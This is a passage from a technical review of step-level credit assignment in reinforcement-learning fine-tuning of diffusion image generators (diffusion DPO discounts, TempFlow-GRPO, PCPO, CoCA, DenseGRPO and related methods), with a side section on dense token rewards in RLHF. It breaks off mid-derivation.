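The simplest alternative to uniform credit multiplies each step's signal by a weight chosen before training, with larger weights for steps the developer considers more important. The weight depends only on the step number, so it is the same whether the step improved a particular image or spoiled it. It also scales the signal and its noise by the same factor. A schedule can still speed up learning if it concentrates updates on steps whose effect on the score is easier to detect, but when all steps share one network, unequal weights can also change what the network has learned by the end of training.

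### A discount that favours early steps

Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, proposed an early schedule of this kind for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a generator on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. Relative to the original generator, it makes the preferred image's trajectory more probable and the rejected image's trajectory less probable. Earlier versions for image generators assumed one hidden reward for the whole trajectory. Yang and colleagues instead assumed a hidden reward $\ell_k$, between 0 and 1, for every step, and measured a trajectory's quality by a discounted sum:

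$$e(\tau)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,\ell_k$$

Here $k$ counts the steps already taken from pure noise, so a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives early steps more weight. Yang and colleagues argue that people first check an image's shapes and its match with the prompt, which the early steps determine, and only then look at fine detail. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the last step carries 0.6% as much as the first.

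Let $d_k=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the logarithm of how much more probable step $k$ is under the current policy than under the original generator. With a plus sign for the preferred trajectory and a minus sign for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L=\log\big(1+e^{-CD}\big),\qquad D=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(d_k^+-d_k^-\big)$$

where $C$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary DPO loss for whole trajectories. In practice, Yang and colleagues do not compute the full sum. They draw one or three steps per pair of trajectories, with probabilities proportional to $\gamma^k$, so the discount determines how often each step is trained.

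Their larger experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100,000 generated trajectories and more than 100,000 training prompts, with HPSv2 labeling the preferred image in each pair. On 3,200 new prompts, the average HPSv2 score was 27.12 for the original model, 29.04 after training with $\gamma=1$ and 30.09 with $\gamma=0.9$. HPSv2 was used for both training and evaluation, but a separate aesthetic score also rose, from 5.62 to 5.94 with $\gamma=1$ and 6.31 with $\gamma=0.9$. Human evaluators preferred the discounted version's image to the $\gamma=1$ version's in 65.1% of comparisons. For the discounted version, values of $C$ from 7.5 to 20 all gave average HPSv2 scores between 29.79 and 30.09, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of $C$.

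A discount can be too strong. In the large experiment, $\gamma=0.95$ slightly overtook 0.9 towards the end of training. On a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", $\gamma=0.8$ learned faster than 0.9 during the first fifth of training. It then became less stable and finished lower, though still above $\gamma=1$. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a strong discount leads to overfitting and neglects the late steps that produce detail.

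### Does the discount keep the original objective?

The derivation of this loss relies on a lemma about reward shaping. Yang and colleagues add an arbitrary function of the present state, $\Phi(s)$, to the reward of every step and prove that the best policy stays the same. Their proof treats each state separately. In a given state, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is

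$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\ell(s,a)/C}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $\Phi(s)$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(s)$ by $e^{\Phi(s)/C}$, which cancels. This is correct for their objective, because it takes the states from a fixed distribution, generated by an older policy, and the choice of action has no influence on which states occur.

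In actual denoising, the action is the next state, so the policy affects which bonuses it collects. Suppose the first step can lead to state $X$, from which the finished image scores 1.0, or to state $Y$, from which it scores 0.8. If $\Phi(X)=0$ and $\Phi(Y)=0.5$, the totals become 1.0 and 1.3, and the generator learns to produce the worse image. Yang and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues for this kind of shaping, but that theorem covers only bonuses equal to the change in a potential. With such bonuses, the step out of $Y$ would cancel the 0.5.

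Yang and colleagues use the lemma to justify dropping the values of $Z$, which cannot be computed. They show that some choice of $\Phi$ makes these values larger, in total, for the better trajectory. The $\Phi$ in their proof has to favour the better trajectory by more than the sum of all the discounts, about 9.95 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps. That is more than the largest possible difference in quality between two trajectories. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the better trajectory would then win more than 99.99% of comparisons, which describes human preference poorly.

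The loss has a simpler justification that needs neither the lemma nor hidden step rewards. Suppose the objective is the expected score of the finished image minus a KL penalty whose strength at step $k$ is $C\gamma^k$. Let $U(x)$ be the highest value of this objective that any policy can reach from state $x$. Solving for the best policy one step at a time, as in the formula above, gives

$$C\gamma^k\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=U(\text{next state})-U(\text{present state})$$

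Summing over a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r(x_0,c)-U(x_T)$. For two images from the same starting noise, $U(x_T)$ also cancels, so $CD$ equals the difference between their scores, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

The full loss thus keeps the original score but changes the penalty, which weakens with every step. A fully trained generator would be freer to depart from the original model at late steps, even though the discount speeds up learning at early steps. The large experiment drew only one step per pair, so it fitted each step to the comparison separately. The discount then affects only how fast the network learns at each step, provided the network is flexible enough to fit all the steps.

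### The opposite schedule

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rhetorical Text-to-Image Generation via Two-layer Diffusion Policy Optimization*, chose a schedule that favours late steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to illustrate figurative sentences such as "My bedroom is a pig sty" without drawing a pig. Their method, Rhet2Pix, multiplies the image's advantage by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps remaining, so later steps get a larger signal. Like Yang and colleagues, they believe that early steps set the layout and late steps refine objects and detail. They conclude that late steps deserve more credit because these steps refine meaning and appearance.

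Both schedules follow from a plausible account of how images form, so that account alone is not a reason to prefer either. Rhet2Pix reached a higher combined alignment score than DDPO (0.44 against 0.28), but it also breaks each sentence into a series of increasingly detailed prompts and trains the generator on them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their discount with equal weights, so the result is not evidence for favouring late steps.

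The strength of a schedule matters as well as its direction. In CoCA's tests of power schedules, an exponent of 0.5 helped slightly and an exponent of 1.5 did worse.

### Weights derived from the sampler

A schedule need not rest on a judgement about what people notice in pictures. Even under uniform credit, the sampler gives the steps unequal multipliers, because the size of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ depends on the noise schedule. For the stochastic sampler of flow-matching models, differentiating the log-probability of a step gives the network's velocity gradient times the random draw $\xi$ times a factor

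$$\kappa_s=\frac{\sqrt\delta}{\sigma_s}\Big(1+\frac{(1-s)\,\sigma_s^2}{2s}\Big)$$

up to sign, where $\delta$ is the length of the step. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_s=a\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$ with a constant $a$, which makes $\kappa_s$ proportional to $\sqrt{\delta(1-s)/s}$. For steps of equal length, the factor is nine times as large at $s=0.1$, near the finished image, as at $s=0.9$, near pure noise.

He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, regard this as a mismatch because late steps dominate the updates but hardly change the picture. They measured a step's influence by adding noise only at that step and running the rest of the generation deterministically. Across 200 prompts with 24 images each, the final PickScore varied most when the noise was added in the first three steps and hardly at all when it was added near the end. They therefore weight each step's loss by $\sigma_s\sqrt\delta$,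 the standard deviation of the noise that the step adds, scaled so that the weights average 1. The product of this weight and $\kappa_s$ is proportional to $\delta$, so steps of equal length get equal multipliers.

On the GenEval benchmark, this weighting raised the score after 1,200 training steps from 0.82 with unweighted Flow-GRPO to 0.92, a large effect for a change that adds almost no overhead. The difference reflects training speed, however, because unweighted Flow-GRPO eventually reached 0.95.

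The multiplier $\kappa_s$ alone does not show that uniform credit favours late steps on average. Suppose the noise is small enough for the final score to change in proportion to a step's random displacement, with slope $h_s$. The average product of the draw $\xi$ and the score is then $\sigma_s\sqrt\delta\,h_s$. Multiplying by $\kappa_s$ gives the step's average contribution to the update:

$$\kappa_s\,\sigma_s\sqrt\delta\;h_s=\delta\Big(1+\frac{(1-s)\,\sigma_s^2}{2s}\Big)h_s$$

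With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the bracket is the same for every step. The late step at $s=0.1$ has a multiplier nine times as large, but its random displacement is one-ninth as large, so the two cancel. Uniform credit already weights the average contributions by step length and slope.

Most of an image's advantage comes from other steps and from the starting noise. $\kappa_s$ multiplies that part too, and the resulting noise does not cancel. If the slopes are equal, the late step therefore adds nine times as much noise to the update as the early step, for the same average signal. A step that adds more noise to the image changes it more, so its effect on the score is easier to detect. TempFlow-GRPO gives these steps more weight, which reduces the variance of the update. The weighting also cuts the late step's average contribution to a ninth of the early one's, so the expected update no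 longer follows the original objective.

The single-step measurements give some support to the assumption of equal slopes. He and colleagues report that variation in the score closely tracks the amount of noise added. If the two are proportional, the score is about equally sensitive to a displacement of a given size at any step, and early steps influence PickScore more largely because the sampler adds more noise there. This might not hold for a reward for legible small print.

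The weights have another role when training uses trajectory branching, the main technique in TempFlow-GRPO. Branching compares images that differ only in the noise added at one step, and the standard deviation of the scores within such a group is proportional to $\sigma_s\sqrt\delta$. Dividing by it to compute the advantage removes this factor, and the weight puts it back. With branching, the schedule therefore corrects a distortion caused by normalising the scores, apart from differences in slope, whereas it introduces a new distortion when training does not use branching.

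### Credit in proportion to step length

Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, arrived at almost the same weights by a different argument. They regard the uneven multipliers as an accident of the sampler's mathematics and replace them with multipliers proportional to the length of each step. For flow-matching models, they change the weights in the loss. For diffusion models, they adjust the noise the sampler adds at each step until all the multipliers are equal. They also replace the probability ratio in the loss with its logarithm, which is less sensitive to rounding errors.

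Uneven multipliers also cause clipping to discard more updates at steps where $\kappa_s$ is large. At those steps, a small change in the network's output changes the step's probability a lot, so the ratio reaches the clipping limit sooner. Lee and Ye found that their method clipped fewer updates in every setting, a benefit that does not depend on which steps deserve credit.

They measured speed by the number of training epochs needed to reach a given reward.

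| Method and model | Reward | Target | Epochs, original | Epochs, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | 6.90 | 147 | 118 |
| DDPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | BERTScore (text similarity) | 0.52 | 191 | 146 |
| DanceGRPO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2.1 | 0.370 | 236 | 188 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX | HPSv2.1 | 0.360 | 209 | 148 |

PCPO needed 20% to 29% fewer epochs and correspondingly less time. When Lee and Ye added the parts of the method to DDPO one by one, the new weights sped up training the most. In both DanceGRPO comparisons, PCPO also had a significantly better Fréchet inception distance, which measures how closely generated images resemble a reference set, even though its reward was higher. People preferred FLUX images from PCPO after 120 epochs to those from DanceGRPO after 180 or 240. Diversity did not change significantly in these comparisons.

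Lee and Ye present one experiment as evidence against favouring noisy steps. DanceGRPO adds noise at a constant rate but takes short steps while the image is noisy and long ones later, which gives the later steps larger multipliers. When Lee and Ye made all the multipliers equal, which shifted weight towards the early steps, training was slightly faster at first but soon fell behind the original. Training improved when they used their own weights, which shift weight towards the long steps instead.

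This experiment does not contradict the formula of He and colleagues, which depends on the noise a step adds rather than the noise already in the image. In DanceGRPO, the long late steps add the most noise, so the formula would also give them more weight, with nearly the same multipliers as PCPO. The two schedules only seem to conflict because "high-noise step" can refer to either kind of noise. All the results for the two samplers are consistent with the variance argument, because training improved when the weights shifted towards steps that add more noise and got worse when they shifted away.

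### Different rewards at different steps

Developers often combine several reward models, such as one for appearance and one for agreement with the prompt. A preset schedule could apply the prompt reward to the early steps and the appearance reward to the late ones. This would reduce noise if early steps had little effect on appearance, but otherwise the generator would no longer learn how to improve appearance in those steps.

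Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, describe their method as a way of adapting the mixture of rewards to each step. They compute a separate advantage $A_k^i$ for image $i$ under each reward model $k$, and give step $t$ the signal

$$\tilde A_t^i=w_t^i\sum_k c_k^i A_k^i$$

The weight $w_t^i$ depends on how much closer the step brought the image to its finished state. The mixture weights $c_k^i$ vary from image to image but stay the same across steps, so an image whose mixture is 70% appearance and 30% prompt agreement keeps that mixture from the first step to the last. The method therefore does not assign different rewards to different stages of generation.

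The rule for the mixture starts with the non-negative weights that sum to one and bring the combined advantage as close to zero as possible. If an image has advantages of +2 and +0.5, all the weight goes to the reward with +0.5. If it has +2 and −0.5, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give a combined advantage of zero, so the image contributes nothing to training. Li and colleagues recognise that this is too cautious and add a term that favours a larger combined advantage when the image's advantages have a positive sum. The term's strength depends on the image. An image that one reward model rates well and another badly can then still contribute.

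### Training only some of the steps

A weight of zero removes a step from training, which saves computing time because the algorithm no longer calculates an update for it. Lee and Ye tried this with DDPO by training on half the steps. Each epoch took 58% of the usual time and raised the reward by about as much as usual. Updates must therefore have taken about 84% of the time in ordinary training, and generating and scoring images the rest. Training on a tenth of the steps would still take about a quarter of the usual time.

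The saving may reduce image quality. Lee and Ye found that images from the half-step version were worse and less varied at the same aesthetic score. The example they show uses a single prompt, "fish", with four starting noises. It suggests that equal rewards do not guarantee equally good or varied images, but it is too limited to establish how large the loss is or whether other ways of selecting steps would avoid it.

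The half-step version skips updates but keeps the random noise at every step, so noise from untrained steps still affects the score. Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant described in *LaDi-RL* (2026), removes that noise. It samples stochastically in a window of one or two consecutive steps, trains only on those, and runs the other steps deterministically. The whole group can share one trajectory up to the start of the window, so generating the images also takes less compute. Each iteration places the window at random. If every step is equally likely to be selected, all steps have equal weight in the long run, whereas a fixed selection would never train some steps directly.

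E-GRPO selects steps by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next state is. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, it merges consecutive low-entropy steps into a single step with more randomness, trains on that step, and runs the remaining steps deterministically. For the Gaussian steps of an image generator, entropy depends only on the variance of the added noise, which the sampler's schedule fixes in advance. Selecting high-entropy steps is therefore a stricter version of TempFlow-GRPO's weighting, with weights of one and zero instead of a gradual scale. It can find the steps where the noise produces large changes, but it doesn't measure whether those changes affect the reward.

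*Talk2Move* (2026), which trains an image editor to move objects according to written instructions, uses the reward to choose the steps. Before training, the method adds noise to small sets of steps on two to four input images and measures how much the resulting rewards vary. It then sets an exit point at the last of these steps where the variation reaches its maximum. This calibration runs on a single graphics processor and produces a different schedule for each task, so a reward that depended on late detail could keep the late steps in training. However, a variance estimated from so few images is very uncertain. The schedule also stays fixed during training, although training may change which steps affect the reward.

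## Splitting the final score by each step's progress towards the image

*Step-level Reward for Free in RL-based T2I Diffusion Model Fine-tuning* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces contribution-based credit assignment (CoCA), which calculates the weights of the steps separately for each image, whereas a preset schedule gives a step the same weight in every trajectory. Once the generator has finished an image, CoCA gives a step a larger share of the final score the further it moved the noisy state towards that image. The method needs no extra network or reward-model calls, because it uses only states that the sampler has already produced.

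### How CoCA calculates the shares

CoCA measures closeness by cosine similarity, which treats two states as long lists of numbers and compares their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$q_t=\frac{\langle x_t,x_0\rangle}{\|x_t\|\,\|x_0\|}$$

Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and CoCA compares the latents directly. Liao and colleagues preferred this to comparing pictures with a network such as CLIP, because that would require decoding every state into pixels and would give more weight to meaning than to fine detail.

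The change in similarity fluctuates from one step to the next, so CoCA averages it over windows of five steps. Let $m_i$ be the average similarity of the states reached in window $i$, and let $m_0$ be the similarity of the starting noise. The window's contribution $c_i$ and its share $w_i$ are

$$c_i=m_i-m_{i-1},\qquad w_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Every step in the window receives the reward $w_i r$, where $r$ is the image's score.

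CoCA normalises twice. Before the split, it turns the scores for each prompt into advantages, as GRPO does. After the split, it pools the step rewards of all the images for that prompt, subtracts their average from each and divides by their standard deviation.

Suppose a trajectory has six steps, grouped into windows of two. The similarity starts at 0.15 and rises to 0.25, 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The window averages are 0.35, 0.75 and 0.95, so the contributions are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20, and the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. If this image has a PickScore of 22 and the only other image for the prompt has 20, the first normalisation turns these scores into +1 and −1. The six steps of the better image then receive 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

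These rewards add up to 2 rather than 1 because the published formula gives each step the whole share of its window. With windows of five, they add up to five times the score. The extra factor is harmless because it is the same for every image and the second normalisation removes it.

### What progress towards the image measures

A step's share measures how much closer it brought the state to the final image, whether or not that image is good. For example, a step that commits the generator to a hand with six fingers still brings the state closer to the final image, so it earns positive credit if the image scores well for its colours. Liao and colleagues set out to measure each step's contribution to image quality, but their shares measure its progress towards the final image, which is not the same as causing a high score.

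*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) similarly distinguishes how important a state or action is for predicting later states from how valuable it is. Its method divides a trajectory's predicted reward according to this importance. Because importance is not the same as value, the method uses it only as a guide, alongside human comparisons, when training a reward function.

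CoCA could in principle help with the corrected mistakes that worry Savani and colleagues. A step that moves the state away from a good final image gets a negative share of the score, which discourages it. But removing noise tends to raise the state's similarity to the final image at almost every step, so a mistake will usually get a smaller positive share instead.

How much the similarity rises also depends heavily on the noise schedule, as a short calculation shows. A diffusion model's noisy state is approximately

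$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and the schedule fixes $\bar\alpha_t$, which rises from near 0 to 1 during generation. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers at the usual resolution, and in so many dimensions random noise is almost at right angles to any given image. If the image and the noise also have about the same average size, as they roughly do in these latents, then

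$$q_t\approx\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every image, so to this approximation CoCA's shares are another preset schedule. The shares differ between images only by a small correction.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard noise schedule and 50 steps, the first ten steps account for roughly 13% of the rise in similarity, the middle ten for 27% and the last ten for 13%. Liao and colleagues motivate the method by the decisive role of early steps, so this result is odd. Early steps get the most weight only if each step is also credited with the shares of the steps after it. The motivation is also in dispute, since *Do Less, Achieve More* describes early image structure as unstable and distant from the final reward.

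A step's share scales both the signal and the noise in the final score, as a preset weight does. Liao and colleagues observed that splitting the score increased the variance of the returns, and they used a narrower clipping range for the aesthetic reward to keep training stable. They did not compare CoCA with a fixed schedule equal to its average shares, which would have shown how much measuring every trajectory helps.

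### Does the split preserve the policy gradient?

Liao and colleagues claim that their step rewards lead to the same gradient as the original objective. Write $w_k$ for the share of step $k$, scaled so that the shares of all the steps sum to one, and $g_t$ for the gradient of a step's log-probability, as before. Since $k$ counts down to the finished image, the steps after $t$ have smaller numbers. The claimed equality is

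$$\mathbb E\Big[\,r\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\,r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t}w_k\Big)g_t\Big]$$

On the left, every step receives the sum of all the shares, which is the full score. This is uniform credit, so the split has no effect. On the right, each step receives only its own share and those of later steps.

The two sides differ even when all the shares are equal, because the right-hand side then gives later steps less weight.

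The proof goes wrong where it drops the earlier steps' shares, which is valid only if the present step cannot change them. Liao and colleagues assume that it cannot, because they take the Markov property to mean that each step's reward depends only on past decisions. But the reward $w_kr$ depends on the final score and the similarity to the final image, and neither exists until the last step. The Markov property restricts only how the next state depends on the present one, so it does not prevent later decisions from affecting an earlier step's reward.

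How much this matters depends on whether the shares vary between images. If they were the same for every image, the right-hand side would be a weighted sum of the correct contributions, and would have the same effects as any preset schedule in a shared network. Shares that vary with the outcome can make the update favour the wrong choice, as in the earlier example where the last step received 20% of a score of 1.0 but 50% of a score of 0.8. The noise-schedule calculation suggests that CoCA's shares differ far less between images than in that example. Its bias may well be small, but that would be because it splits the score in nearly the same way for every image.

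Second, Liao and colleagues argue that CoCA is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the sum of the shares so far. However, a potential has to be a function of the state, and one half-finished state can lead to many images with different scores. The best policy still stays the same because the shares add up to the original score. As with any redistribution, this guarantee does not cover an update that leaves out some of the shares.

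The paper is unclear about which signal the training uses. The gradient formula credits each step with its own share and all later ones, but the second normalisation turns each step's own share directly into an advantage. One experiment makes it unlikely that every step received the sum of all the shares. Liao and colleagues mixed the split reward with the original one, in proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and the aesthetic score rose from 7.10 at $\beta=0$ to 7.17 at $\beta=0.5$ and 7.58 at $\beta=1$. Both rewards have the same total, so $\beta$ would have made no difference if every step had received that total. The score at $\beta=0$ practically matches DDPO's, which is consistent with crediting each step with its own and later rewards. The original reward arrives only at the last step, so a method that used each step's own reward would have trained only that step.

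### The precedent in language models

CoCA's argument from shaping closely follows an earlier one about text. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its reward model usually scores only the finished answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score $r$ using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the network draws on each token when it computes the score. The method takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over the attention heads and rescales them to sum to one over the generated tokens, so token $i$ with weight $\alpha_i$ receives $\alpha_i r$. The reward model already calculates these weights, so the split adds almost no computation.

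Chan and colleagues' potential is likewise the final score times the sum of the weights so far. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the text so far determines the ending, and the potential is at least a function of the state for a given policy. During training, however, the model samples its tokens, so the same beginning can lead to many endings, just as fresh noise can turn one noisy state into many images. The attention weights also come from the finished text, so a later token can change an earlier token's share. Chan and colleagues state that their proof requires keeping some of the original reward, yet in their main test of different mixtures, the reward rose steadily as they replaced more of the original.

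The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method with clipped updates and a second network that predicts later rewards. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Attention-based split | Whole score at the end | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
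| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, the attention-based split matched the ordinary method's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, an automated judge preferred its answers 69% of the time. But an equal split, which contains no information about which tokens mattered, produced most of the same improvement in dialogue reward. When Chan and colleagues made the reviews longer, the ordinary method became unstable, while every method that spread out the score, including the equal split, stayed stable.

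The effect of an equal split is uncertain. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the review and dialogue tasks with Chan and colleagues' implementation and found the reverse on both. An equal split scored higher than the ordinary method on reviews (7.73 against 6.86) and lower in dialogue (6.17 against 6.93). They measured the reward on test prompts after training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

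Cao and colleagues also criticise attention as a measure of contribution. Attention weights are never negative, so a phrase that lowers the score of a good review still gets positive credit, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In Cao and colleagues' example, much of the credit goes to the final full stop. They instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They score the text with different parts blanked out and credit each part with the average change it makes to the score. Automated judges preferred the resulting models to those trained with attention-based credit in 60.3% of comparisons on summaries and 54.9% on following instructions. This method has no obvious equivalent for denoising, because one cannot blank out a step and keep the rest of the image.

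None of these results is strong evidence for CoCA. PPO's second network has to learn how early tokens affect a much later reward, and Chan and colleagues found that token rewards greatly reduced its prediction error. DDPO has no such network and applies the final score directly to every step, so CoCA cannot benefit in this way.

### What the ablations show

Liao and colleagues varied the parts of CoCA one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal, and also tested on eight animals not in the training set. Every score below is from the reward model used in training.

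| Variant | Reward | Training animals | New animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging (window of 1) | ImageReward | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| Window of 2 | ImageReward | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| Window of 5 | ImageReward | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| Cosine similarity | Aesthetic | 7.58 | 7.41 |
| Distance ($\ell_2$) | Aesthetic | 7.53 | 7.36 |
| Scores of predicted images | Aesthetic | 6.68 | 6.56 |
| First normalisation only | Aesthetic | 7.50 | 7.29 |
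| Second normalisation only | Aesthetic | 4.11 | 3.80 |
| Both normalisations | Aesthetic | 7.58 | 7.41 |

The settings list a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance, including the 0.05 between cosine similarity and distance. The two measures are also closely related. For states of equal length, the squared distance to the final image falls linearly as the cosine rises, so squared distance would give each step the same share as cosine similarity, while plain distance would give late steps a larger share. The window of five did best on both sets of animals, although a window of two did slightly worse than no window on the training animals.

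Training with the second normalisation alone reduced the aesthetic score from the untrained model's 5.57 to 4.11, although training was supposed to raise the score. That drop is much too large to be chance. Liao and colleagues say that this normalisation makes the updates more robust, but the opposite happened when they used it alone.

The two images with PickScores of 22 and 20 suggest an explanation. Suppose the image with a score of 20 made more of its progress early, so its shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The table shows the signal each step receives if training uses only that step's share.

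| Image | Normalisation | Steps 1–2 | Steps 3–4 | Steps 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 22 | both | +0.71 | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| Score 20 | both | −1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Score 22 | second only | −0.60 | +1.60 | −0.60 |
| Score 20 | second only | +1.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

With both normalisations, training encourages every step of the better image and discourages every step of the worse one. Without the first, the shares multiply the raw scores of 22 and 20, which are nearly equal, so a step's reward depends almost entirely on its share. Subtracting the pooled average then encourages whichever steps made more progress than average, even in the worse image. The six signals for each image still add up to the right total, but the individual steps get the wrong signals. This adds a lot of noise to training, and also adds bias when the shares differ between images.

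The same arithmetic explains why the second normalisation adds little to the first. After the first, the advantages of the images for a prompt sum to zero. Every image's shares have the same total, so the step rewards pooled across those images also sum to zero, and their average is zero. The second normalisation therefore only divides the step rewards for each prompt by a constant. Each image's step rewards no longer add up to its original score, but for any one prompt their totals stay in proportion to the images' advantages.

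The variant that used scores of predicted images set each step's share by how much the predicted image's score changed at that step. It did worse than DDPO, which reached 7.11. Liao and colleagues conclude that a reward model cannot reliably judge unfinished images, but the way CoCA calculates shares could also be the cause. CoCA divides each change by the sum of all the changes, which is safe for cosine similarity because it always rises from near 0 to 1. The predicted image's score may rise very little overall, which produces enormous shares, or it may fall, which gives shares the wrong sign. The experiment tests predicted scores as a way of dividing the final score, and using the changes themselves as rewards might give a different result.

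## Scoring predicted images and rewarding each step's improvement

CoCA's ablation used scores of predicted images only to divide up the final score. Three methods from early 2026 instead reward each denoising step with the change it makes in the predicted image's score. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first in January. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced TP-GRPO in February, and Savani and colleagues introduced Stepwise-Flow-GRPO in March. All three methods extend Flow-GRPO, and their main experiments fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten denoising steps.

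### Two ways to predict the finished image

The quickest prediction takes a single jump. In a flow-matching model, subtracting $s$ times the velocity $\varepsilon-x_0$ from the mixture $x_s=(1-s)x_0+s\varepsilon$ gives back $x_0$ exactly. But many clean images could lie behind the same noisy state, and the network can only learn their average velocity. The calculation therefore gives their average:

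$$\hat x_0=x_s-s\,v(x_s)=\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_s]$$

This is a form of Tweedie's formula, a statistical result for estimating a quantity from a noisy measurement. The sampler has already computed $v$, so the prediction is almost free. (Savani and colleagues' main text has the predicted noise in place of the velocity, which would dim the image by a factor of $1-s$. Their appendix has the correct form.)

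An average of several images is usually blurred. If a noisy state could become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the prediction shows faint traces of both. The one-jump estimate is the score of this blend, while the value function is the average of the scores each possible image would get. If each cat would score 22 and the blend scores 18, the state's value is 22 but the one-jump estimate is 18.

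The alternative is to finish the image with the ODE sampler, which produces one sharp picture. Savani et al. run five ODE steps from every state, while Deng et al. and Tong et al. run all the remaining steps. With ten denoising steps, the first method takes 50 extra network evaluations per image and the second takes 55, so using five steps saves little. With 40 denoising steps, the figures would be 200 and 820.

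### From scores to training signals

In all three methods, the potential $\Phi(x_t)$ is the score of the image predicted from $x_t$, with $\Phi(x_0)=r$. The signal for a step is normally only its gain in $\Phi$, so the result depends on how close $\Phi$ is to the value function.

| | DenseGRPO | TP-GRPO | Stepwise-Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODE steps per prediction | all remaining | all remaining | 5 |
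| Normalisation of gains | each step separately | each step separately | all steps together |
| Starting noise in a group | separate | separate | shared |
| Noise during sampling | adjusted for each step | as in Flow-GRPO | as in Flow-GRPO, or a cleaner sampler |
| Credit for later gains | none | at some steps | none |

Normalisation determines how much each step counts. Suppose two images have gains of +0.10 and −0.10 at an early step and +0.01 and −0.01 at a late one. Normalising each step separately turns both pairs into +1 and −1. Normalising them together gives ±1.41 for the early step and ±0.14 for the late one, which preserves their relative size. If the gains are true advantages, only joint normalisation weights the steps relative to each other as the original objective requires. Savani and colleagues found that training was faster with joint normalisation, although both versions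 eventually reached similar rewards.

Joint normalisation subtracts the same average from the gain at every step. If every image tends to gain at an early step, the update reinforces every random displacement at that step. These contributions cancel on average but add noise. Savani and colleagues tried subtracting a running average for each step, which should remove this noise, and saw no significant improvement.

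Sharing the starting noise should matter less here than under uniform credit. Each step's gain is the change in estimated reward over that step, so it already excludes most of the benefit of favorable starting noise.

DenseGRPO scored higher than Flow-GRPO on every reward it trained on. Its PickScore on test prompts was 24.64, against 23.31 for Flow-GRPO and 23.63 for a version of Flow-GRPO that used CoCA's shares. In the same order, the three methods scored 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 on GenEval, and 0.95, 0.92 and 0.93 on a test in which a text-recognition program reads words in the image. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO finished with a higher reward than Flow-GRPO in three of four settings. After training on PickScore, it scored 0.71 on GenEval against Flow-GRPO's 0.68 when both used classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. Without guidance, both scored 0.60.

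### Is a noise-free completion a fair estimate?

The ODE completion is one of the many images that a state can lead to during training. Tong and colleagues argue that it can represent the average of the SDE outcomes, because the two samplers produce the same distribution of images.

This argument fails because equal distributions over all states don't imply equal outcomes from each state. They do imply that, for a given prompt, the scores of ODE completions have the right average at every step. But the estimate for a particular state can still be too high or too low, as long as the errors cancel across states. Having the right average is still an advantage over one-jump predictions, whose scores tend to rise as the images become less blurry. Liao and colleagues plotted the aesthetic score of predicted images and found such a rise, followed by a plateau.

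A simplified case shows how large the errors can be. Suppose each "image" is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve, and a noisy state lies $z$ standard deviations above the average for its noise level. With infinitely small steps, every prediction has an exact formula. Let

$$q=\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}}$$

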